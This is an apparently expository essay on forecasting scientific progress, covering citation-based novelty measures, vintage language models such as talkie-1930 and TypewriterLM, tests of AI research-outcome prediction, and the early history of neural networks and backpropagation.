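### Novel papers and prescient ones

Luck should even out across many papers, but a bias against novelty would persist, and there is some evidence of one. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles from 2001 across all fields. They counted a new combination whenever a paper's reference list included two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave it more weight if the two journals had little in common. Only about 11% of papers made any new combination, and they called the top 1% highly novel.

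Highly novel papers had both more failures and more great successes. They were more likely than other papers to be among the most cited 1% after about fifteen years, but not after three. The extra citations came from other fields, as with the sleeping beauties. Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors (fewer citations per recent paper, on average). A funder who judges scientists by early citations and journal standing would therefore tend to undervalue the work most likely to have a large influence later.

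A new pair of journals is a rough sign of a new idea, and it would miss a radical theory that cites only familiar sources. Klavans and colleagues report that when two of them re-examined an earlier measure based on unusual pairs of journals, they found that most of its link with citations came from a small number of extremely influential journals. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, who used a different measure.

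Most unusual combinations are rare because they are not worth making. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) try to pick out the fruitful ones with a measure they call prescience. They train a model on each year's papers to estimate how likely any set of keywords, or of cited journals, is to occur together. A paper's surprise is the negative logarithm of this likelihood. Its prescience is its surprise in the year of publication minus its surprise under the model trained two years later. If a combination's likelihood rose from one in a million to one in a thousand over those two years, its surprise fell from 13.8 to 6.9, which gives a prescience of 6.9. The paper's combination was unusual when it appeared but became more common as others combined the same things.

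Across tens of millions of articles since 1990, prescient papers were more likely to be in the most cited tenth than papers that were merely surprising. Part of this link is probably automatic, since people who take up a paper's combination of ideas will often cite it. The measure also doesn't distinguish a paper that changed its field from one that reached the same ideas slightly before everyone else. Lockhart and colleagues attribute prescience to "leadership or luck".

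Lockhart and colleagues use prescience to compare countries, and find that American and European papers more often draw on combinations of disciplines that later become normal, while Chinese scientists lead in areas that are already growing quickly. The measure comes too late to pick out individual ideas, because nobody can calculate a paper's prescience until two years after publication. They chose this very short period because they wanted to describe who leads science now, but it also makes the measure miss any paper whose ideas took ten years to become ordinary.

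## What do experiments with language models show about foreseeing research?

Researchers can train a language model using only text written before 1911, then question it about 1912 as often as they like. They can't do this with people, because the physicists of 1911 are dead and everyone alive today knows something about how physics turned out. Old documents are free of that knowledge, but researchers can't use them to get answers to new questions.

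Experiments with old text can test predictions decades ahead, but they use weak models. Other researchers use much stronger models and test them on research published within a year or two of the models' training cutoff.

### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

An ordinary language model is of little use for forecasting from the standpoint of 1911, because its training data describes what happened next. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that instructing a current model to act as if its training data ended earlier does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

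Disguising the question is difficult too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) had to say which of two rival proposals reinterpreted existing physics. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right 87% of the time when the proposals had their usual names, but only 48% of the time when the experimenters had renamed everything, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. It still always got relativity right under false names, because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable even with different symbols. Memory of history can't be the whole explanation for the drop, since two of the five pairs were invented for the test and the model also did better on those when the original names were kept. The names may have contained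 hints.

The alternative is to train a vintage language model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

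All this text was on paper, so a machine had to transcribe it. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reaches only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

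A model trained only to continue text is poor at conversation. Engineers normally fix this by training it further on example questions and answers, but modern examples would introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues instead used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias for the first round of this training. They then had current Claude models score talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge left modern traces. After this process, an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a web article.

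Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Every word of an answer in its practice examples had to come from a single old source passage, except for a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

### Leakage

Leakage is later information that slips into data meant to stop at a cutoff. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or a footnote to an old one. Levine and colleagues trained a program to spot documents with anachronistic phrases and removed those documents, but some got through. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

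TypewriterLM had some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the way their main collection dates journals. It dates each volume by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s could be counted as text from before 1913 if the journal was old enough.

Leaks like these could ruin an experiment on foresight. If a model trained on text up to 1930 predicted that Germany would be divided, researchers would have to rule out that it had learned this from a footnote added later before they could call it a forecast. A few sentences of leaked text may be enough to reveal a later idea in physics.

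To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events, some from before each model's cutoff and some from after. To count as strictly correct, an answer had to give the right year and add something not in the question. The last column of the table shows each model's accuracy, before any conversational training, on the harder part of a standard set of school science questions. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

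| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% |

The low figures for later events don't rule out leaks. Talkie scored 0.0% although it certainly has some information about the New Deal. TypewriterLM recalled only about one in sixteen of the events before its cutoff, though its training text must describe many of them. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, recalling 0.1% of later events would mean that its training text describes one or two percent of them.

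### Surprise, measured in bits per byte

A language model gives every possible text a probability, so researchers can measure how unexpected a description of a later event is without asking the model anything. They call this quantity surprise. If $P$ is the probability of the text, then

$$\text{surprise in bits per byte}=\frac{-\ln P}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}.$$

Dividing a description's surprise by its length in bytes (one byte per English letter) allows a fair comparison between short and long descriptions. An 80-byte sentence with probability $2^{-80}$ has a surprise of 1 bit per byte. At 1.4 bits per byte, its probability would be $2^{-112}$, about four billion times smaller.

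Levine and colleagues calculated talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Surprise for the vintage models began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. Surprise for Llama 3.1, a modern model they used for comparison, was flat across the centuries and fell slightly for recent decades.

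This is reasonable evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked, since a model that had learned about later events would not find them harder. Luo and colleagues caution that it can't rule out leakage, and it is even weaker evidence about foresight.

A sentence's surprise depends on its wording as well as on the event it describes. A sentence about the first transistor is improbable for a model of 1930 partly because the word "transistor" didn't exist yet. A sentence about a new president can be surprising because of the name, even if the model's training text made that party's victory likely. The levelling off after the 1960s might mean that 1970 and 2000 are equally hard to foresee from 1930, or only that the words in the later descriptions are already about as unfamiliar as they can be. A better test would compare a true description with a false one in similar words, such as a landing on the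 Moon in 1969 and a landing on Mars in 1969. If the true version was consistently less surprising, and leakage couldn't explain the difference, the model would have shown some foresight.

### Learning a later method, and inventing one

Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could use a method that nobody had in 1930. They gave vintage models of several sizes a set of Python programming problems, with a few working programs as examples and a hundred attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, the examples included a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding program by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus.

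That success is small but relevant, because talkie could apply an old idea, undoing an operation, to an unfamiliar notation. The vintage models' results also improved slowly as the models got larger. The test resembles explaining neural networks to a mathematician in 1950, who could have followed the explanation without being able to come up with the method herself.

Testing whether a model can conceive of a later invention is harder. Levine and colleagues suggest using inventions and ideas from after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. The same cases could test whether a model can recognize an important invention. An experimenter could describe Carlson's process in the language of 1930, mix it with patents that proved unimportant, and ask the model which ones would matter.

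In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) that summer. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models. Two projects published in October applied the method to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840.

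### Could a model of 1911 find general relativity?

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything a human mind can.

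Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given rules, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He then argues as follows:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost no data that called for it. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet.
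2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs premises and Einstein had to invent his.
3. Einstein found the crucial premise by imagining what a falling person would feel. Someone in free fall feels no gravity, and someone in an accelerating lift in deep space feels a pull just like gravity. He concluded that the two are physically equivalent.
4. Language models have no bodily experience from which to run such a simulation, so they are "structurally incapable" of this leap.

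Zahavy grants that a modern model could plausibly do the rest. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to recover from this mistake. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find and remove a mistake like that.

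If Zahavy is right, Hassabis chose the wrong year. By Zahavy's chronology, Einstein had the idea about falling in 1907, while writing a review article on relativity, and it was in print well before 1911. A model trained on everything published by 1911 would already have the leap in its training data, leaving mostly the mathematical work that Zahavy thinks AI can do. A test of the leap would need a cutoff of about 1906. Einstein also published in German, while TypewriterLM's text is almost entirely from American and British collections, so the training data for a model like it might not include his idea at all.

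Several critics deny that the leap needs a body, and Balani and Panda (2026) summarise two of them in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory in largely deductive steps. The thought experiment therefore wasn't the only way to reach them, but a model limited to what was known in 1911 couldn't have used Feynman's method, because quantum field theory came later. Farmer describes a kind of abduction in which someone notices that two separately developed ideas are really the same. Physicists had long known that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and a thinker without a body might have seen why that mattered.

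Balani and Panda's counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units, $E=h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the radiation's frequency and $h$ is a constant. In their account, Planck didn't need to imagine a physical experience such as falling off a roof, because classical physics made the absurd prediction that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, and this forced him to change the rules. The example works against Zahavy, but the history is doubtful. Planck first found a formula that fitted new laboratory measurements, then introduced the units of energy some weeks later to derive it. Physicists came to see the prediction of infinite energy as a crisis only afterwards. Planck's discovery therefore owed more to data than Balani and Panda allow.

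They go on to argue that a system will abandon its basic rules only if being wrong physically harms it, and that a language model with fixed parameters suffers no such harm. This seems no better supported than Zahavy's claim about bodies. A mathematician who finds a contradiction in her own assumptions can drop them without suffering any physical harm.

Some researchers have tried to test parts of the dispute experimentally. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two on fourteen models and 259 problems. It finds that several models can give up their usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out, and produce a correct one. But the experimenters supplied the conditions in these problems, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions a new theory should meet. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy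 in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) splits the reasoning that led from Kepler to Newton and Einstein into four parts and tests each separately.

Vintage models are still far too small to settle the matter. On the harder school science questions, TypewriterLM did only slightly better than guessing, and GPT-1900 did no better. Models this weak can't be expected to rebuild the theory of gravity, and their failure to do so would not be evidence about larger models. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of compute. Talkie did worse on average, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that poor transcription and the different subject matter of old text are partly responsible. A vintage model's failures may therefore come from badly transcribed text as well as from the limits of what people knew at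 the time.

Frontier models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the view that language models can only repeat what people already know is no longer believable. This doesn't quite refute Zahavy, who had allowed for AI proofs of open questions. Somebody else had stated those problems, whereas Einstein had to see that there was one. But this distinction is weaker than it sounds, since a hard proof can require new concepts. One physicist's memory of how he got an idea is also weak evidence for a claim as strong as "structurally incapable".

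*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) favours historical tests and describes one that gives the model the observations available before relativity and some consistency requirements. It mentions Machina Mirabilis, the project behind GPT-1900, as a recent attempt. Showing a model the evidence that led to relativity or quantum theory makes the task much easier than the one physicists faced. In 1900 the spectrum of hot objects was one puzzle among hundreds, and an experimenter who picks it out is using hindsight. A further problem with GPT-1900, as Luo and colleagues point out, is that its conversational training used answers freely written by modern models. If it wrote about packets of energy, the idea might have come from those answers.

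If a model found general relativity without leaked text or evidence selected to help it, that would show that the published record of the time already contained enough to reach the theory. A failure would be ambiguous, because physicists also learned from laboratories, lectures and private conversations that left little trace in print.

### Which of two ideas works better?

To test forecasts only months ahead, researchers can use much better models, because a model trained up to 2024 can learn from the whole web. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can recognise a good idea in AI research before anyone publishes the results. For each question, they described two methods with the same purpose, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which had scored better on a set of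 standard tests. They took the methods and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

Without special training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, and newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did about equally well. After training on the 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 got 77% right. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

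Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model contradicted itself. Random guesses each time would have scored 25%. They describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about twice that rate. The score doesn't show how much of the other 48.1% came from contradictions and how much from consistent wrong answers.

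For a human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority decided. The results were:

| Who predicted | Pairs right out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
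| GPT-4.1 after training, with a tool for finding earlier papers | 29 | 64.4% |

The specialists did no better than chance, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, a specialist sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. This fits the NeurIPS experiments, in which reviewers disagreed about which papers were best.

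The machine's advantage is less certain. With only 45 pairs, its score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The 77% on the full test set is stronger evidence, but a model could score well there by working out which method was the researchers' own. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, and researchers seldom publish a paper in which their own new method loses. Wen and colleagues checked for this indirectly. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the model more likely to choose them. In a cleaner test, on 35 unpublished projects, some of them proposed by an AI system, the model got 63.6% right, about midway between 50% and 77%.

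A trained model seems to have some ability to recognise which AI methods will work, perhaps more than specialists who have nine minutes to decide. But it predicts performance on today's tests, which isn't the same as importance, since a method can win on four tests out of five and still be forgotten within a year.

### Whether, how and when

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, cover much more of science. Their benchmark, CUSP, uses 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of those in the natural sciences come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of popular papers and from leaderboards. For each advance, they wrote up to four kinds of question: whether it will happen, which of four approaches will achieve it, how the model would achieve it, and when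 it will appear.

One advance was the finding, reported in December 2025, that drugs acting on the opioid receptor in a certain way could strengthen morphine's effect in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by the end of 2025. It then predicted that somebody would show an altered, false version of the claim. It also picked the wrong approach from four options and guessed that the finding would come in November 2029.

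GPT-5.4 usually did better than this at picking the approach. The table gives the results for all six models, using only advances made after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Whether it will happen (chance 50%) | Which approach (chance 25%) | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 12.6 months late |
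| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4.9 months late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can often give a plausible mechanism but are poor at predicting whether and when an advance will come. Each part of this conclusion needs some qualification.

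The models were at chance on whether an advance would happen, even for advances from before their cutoffs. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on those earlier advances, although its training data could have included the papers themselves, so the chance-level scores don't show a lack of foresight. The questions probably depend on details so fine that even a model with relevant training data gets them wrong. The score for picking the approach was also similar before the cutoff (83%) and after it (79%), so some of that success may come from telling a sensible option from an odd one.

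The dates in CUSP are biased because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026 and leaves out similar ones still to come. Suppose ten comparable discoveries will arrive one a year over the next ten years, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart guesses five and a half years for each. Her guesses are right on average, but if somebody scores her after two years, only the first two discoveries count, and she looks four years too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the advances would have easily beaten every model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

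Forecasts written down in advance avoid this problem, and Wu and colleagues have begun to collect some. They asked models when AI agents would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, given that the best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. An AI system passed 83% the following month, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one case, but its result agrees with those of the biased ones.

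More background knowledge helped only a little. When GPT-5.4 could search for material from before its cutoff, its score for dates rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting it search without that date limit, so that it could find the answer, added another 0.44.

In CUSP, human volunteers did better than GPT-4o when both had the same documents. On 100 advances in AI, the volunteers were right 73% of the time about whether something would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and they picked the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 40%. But GPT-4o was among the weaker models in the study, and this comparison did not include GPT-5.4. Many of the advances had also already happened when the volunteers answered. They skipped any they recognised, but they had lived through the months in question and would have learned a good deal about where AI research had gone. This is a form of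 leakage that no cutoff could remove, and it may be why CUSP's volunteers look so much better than the specialists in Wen's study.

### Proposals compared with later papers

Wu and colleagues tested whether models could conceive an approach themselves, rather than recognize one among four options. They described the problem, asked for a solution, and had another language model compare it with the method in the published paper. GPT-5.4's proposals matched the published method only slightly better than GPT-4o's, scoring 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.2. Scores rose more for specific detail, from 2.9 to 6.2, and for novelty, from 2.4 to 4.9.

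A proposal can be good even if it matches the published work poorly. If a problem can be solved in ten ways, nine good proposals will differ from the one published first. Wu and colleagues also had the proposals rated for feasibility, and the models scored between 4.8 and 6.0, which suggests many were reasonable. Only an experiment could show whether they would have worked. The mismatch still matters to a forecaster because it means the models seldom predicted what the field would do next.

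Another benchmark, PreScience, tests predictions of scientific contributions and contains about 98,000 papers. Wu and colleagues list it as the largest of the scientific benchmarks they compare with their own, but as lacking a controlled knowledge cutoff. This makes it harder to tell whether a model predicted a contribution or recalled it from its training data.

Much stronger models than GPT-5.4 have come out since these tests, so the scores describe what models could do in early 2026. Newer models may not be better at every kind of prediction. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, accuracy in picking the approach rose by 26 percentage points, while accuracy in predicting whether an advance would happen fell by nearly three.

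### From months to decades

Even a future model that did well on all these tests might not be able to see thirty years ahead, because the tests supply most of what a long-range forecaster lacks. Every CUSP question uses existing terms to state a problem that somebody went on to solve. The question about painkillers mentions the receptor, the drugs and the desired effect, so the forecaster doesn't have to think of them.

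Much of the research that will appear in six months is also under way already. A team that publishes in *Nature* in December has usually been working for years, and may have given talks or released early results, so forecasting its paper partly means noticing what people are doing now. Forecasters have no comparable evidence about most of the research of 2056.

Small gaps in a forecaster's concepts also add up. Suppose that each year a tenth of the methods in a field are replaced by ones that rely on concepts nobody has today. After six months, a forecaster with up-to-date knowledge could still describe $0.9^{0.5}$, or 95%, of the methods in use. After thirty years she could describe only $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, and the rest would be unconceived alternatives. The 10% is invented, but at any similar rate a six-month test would hardly detect the problem that dominates over thirty years.

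Poor predictions over months don't imply poor predictions over decades either, because a long trend can be predictable even when individual papers are not. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to whole fields or long-term directions of research.

Researchers could measure how forecasting accuracy changes with the length of the forecast by putting the same questions to models with different training cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a series with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Economists built series like ChronoGPT to test financial forecasts without hindsight, but researchers could also ask each version which of several research methods would be in wide use by 2024. The models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and would probably forecast poorly over any period. But the versions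 in a series are similar in size and design, so if accuracy fell steadily as forecasts lengthened from two years to twenty-five, the longer horizon would be the most likely cause.

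## Were the ideas behind today's AI recognised early?

Today's language models combine a handful of methods recent enough that many of the original papers, reviews and official reports survive. The table gives rough dates for six of the main methods. "Accepted" means that most AI researchers had come to see the method as important. When that happened is a matter of judgement, and another historian could move some of these dates by a few years.

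| Ingredient | First proposed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neural networks | 1943 | 2012 |
| Backpropagation, the usual way to train them | 1960–1970 | 1986 for small networks, 2012 for large ones |
| Training on graphics chips | 2004 | 2012 |
| Attention, and the transformer | 2014 and 2017 | 2017–2018 |
| Next-word prediction at scale | 1948, without the scale | 2020–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1950s, for games | 2024–2025, for language models |

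### Learning machines before AI had a name

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, about networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that start out connected at random and learn from a teacher. In 1950 he explained why he wanted machines to learn. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to program a computer to pass for human in conversation. He thought it would be quicker to build something like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments.

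Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with $10^9$ binary digits of storage would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. Home computers had that much storage by 2000, as he expected, but convincing conversation came only in the 2020s, about two decades later than he predicted. He conceived of learning machines, but described mostly what they would do, not how they would work, because he had no efficient way to adjust a large network.

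McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten men study the subject for two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of its problems. "Neuron nets" came third on their list of seven topics. They thought existing computers might be too slow and small to imitate the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

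Researchers in 1955 were right that they didn't know how to write the programs they needed, such as one that could learn a language, but they greatly underestimated the shortage of computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. A good computer of 1955, doing perhaps 10,000 operations a second, would have needed about a trillion years to do that many.

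McCarthy and colleagues speculated in their proposal that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Claude Shannon was one of the four proposers, but their paragraph on language did not mention his 1948 experiments with next-word statistics.

### The perceptron and its critics

McCulloch and Pitts's artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, first proposed in 1957, learns its weights from examples. In July 1958 the *New York Times* announced his machine, which had 400 light sensors, as an electronic brain that "teaches itself", according to Smithsonian Magazine. *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023) quotes a forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate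 speech. The forecast was right about what neural networks would do, but they reached these milestones only in the 2010s or later, more than fifty years afterwards.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out what such machines can't do. A well-known example is telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for on and 0 for off, and suppose the perceptron answers yes when

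$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>\theta.$$

The perceptron has to output no when both inputs are off, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It has to output yes when only one is on, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be greater than $\theta$. But then their sum is also greater than $\theta$, so it wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved similar limits for harder questions, such as whether all the parts of a drawing are connected.

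A second layer of neurons solves the two-input problem. One neuron fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and a third answers yes if only the first fires. However, Rosenblatt's learning rule could train only a single layer. In a passage quoted on Quotewise, Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension [to many layers] is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

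O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, but that verdict owes a lot to hindsight. Minsky and Papert reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's schemes, with generally disappointing results. The machines usually did quite well on very simple problems but rapidly got worse on harder ones, and making them bigger or running them longer usually didn't help much. This was a fair description of networks that nobody could train properly. Minsky and Papert failed to recognise how important many-layered networks would be, but they did identify what was missing, a way to train them.

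People often blame Minsky and Papert's book for ending research on neural networks. The two replied in 1988 that the work had already slowed for lack of new results, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert tells the story as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants to keep all the research money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill her rival. If this is even partly accurate, their scepticism was also part of a competition for funding.

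Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, which he formed in two months of reading and correspondence. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he singled out the "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. If each step of a proof allows ten choices, there are $10^{20}$ possible proofs of twenty steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Lighthill thought programs worked only when people built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. He expected AI to split into separate specialities over the next 25 years.

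Lighthill judged the timing of AI well. In 1972, respected scientists wrote to him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He leaned towards thinking it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later. But he was wrong about which direction of research would succeed, since today's language models learn from text on every subject with very little built-in knowledge of any. His report also led Britain's academic establishment and its funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

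### Backpropagation

To improve a network with a million connections, an engineer needs to know how a small change to each connection would affect the error. Testing them one at a time would take a million runs. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. This calculates all million effects with about as much computation as one extra run.

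When Minsky and Papert wrote that they knew of no good way to train many layers, most of this mathematics was already in print. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces it to papers of 1960 and 1961 by Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, who worked on control problems such as flight paths, and to a simpler derivation by Stuart Dreyfus in 1962. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general method in his master's thesis of 1970, but *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) points out that he did not refer to neural networks. The method was known mostly to people working on other problems, and not to the neural network researchers who needed it.

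Paul Werbos made the connection in his 1974 doctoral thesis. According to *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022), his work attracted little attention because neural network research was at its lowest point. Recognition came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a demonstration that won over many psychologists and computer scientists.

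Even then, backpropagation worked well only for networks with few layers. Deeper networks could take millions of iterations to learn, and enthusiasm faded again. Sceptics in 1995 had good evidence that the method was useful but limited.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that neural networks took so long to succeed partly because the hardware of the time did not suit them. She uses the term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

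Ordinary processors are good at carrying out varied instructions one after another. A neural network needs an enormous number of identical multiplications and additions, and an ordinary processor running one spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Some researchers recognised the problem early. *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a collection of essays from the early 1980s, argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Companies and laboratories built special chips for them around 1990, but most soon disappeared because no consumer market paid for improving them.

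Drawing a video game scene and running a neural network both take huge numbers of simple calculations at once, so gamers paid for the development of chips that also suited neural networks. Researchers began running networks on graphics chips around 2004, mainly to speed up tasks such as reading documents. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Also in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two graphics cards, and within a few years most of the field had changed its mind about neural networks.

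Software also affected which ideas succeeded. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker admits that it is hard to study how research would have gone with different chips in the 1970s. In the comments on an online essay, *The Perceptron Controversy*, readers argued about whether the hardware of the time was really too weak. One estimated that TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to play backgammon very well in the early 1990s, took about $2\times10^{13}$ operations to train. He thought $10,000 of hardware could have done this in about a day in 1970, but that price seems far too low. The fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, cost millions of dollars and performed roughly ten million operations a second, so it would have needed about 23 days. A national laboratory could have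 afforded that, but few researchers could have paid for the dozens of failed attempts that usually come first. Another reader objected that a neural network uses all its weights for every answer, which made it a very wasteful design when memory and circuits were expensive.

Hardware therefore explains the delay to large networks better than the delay to small ones. For small networks, it probably mattered at least as much that hardly anyone in the field knew about backpropagation.

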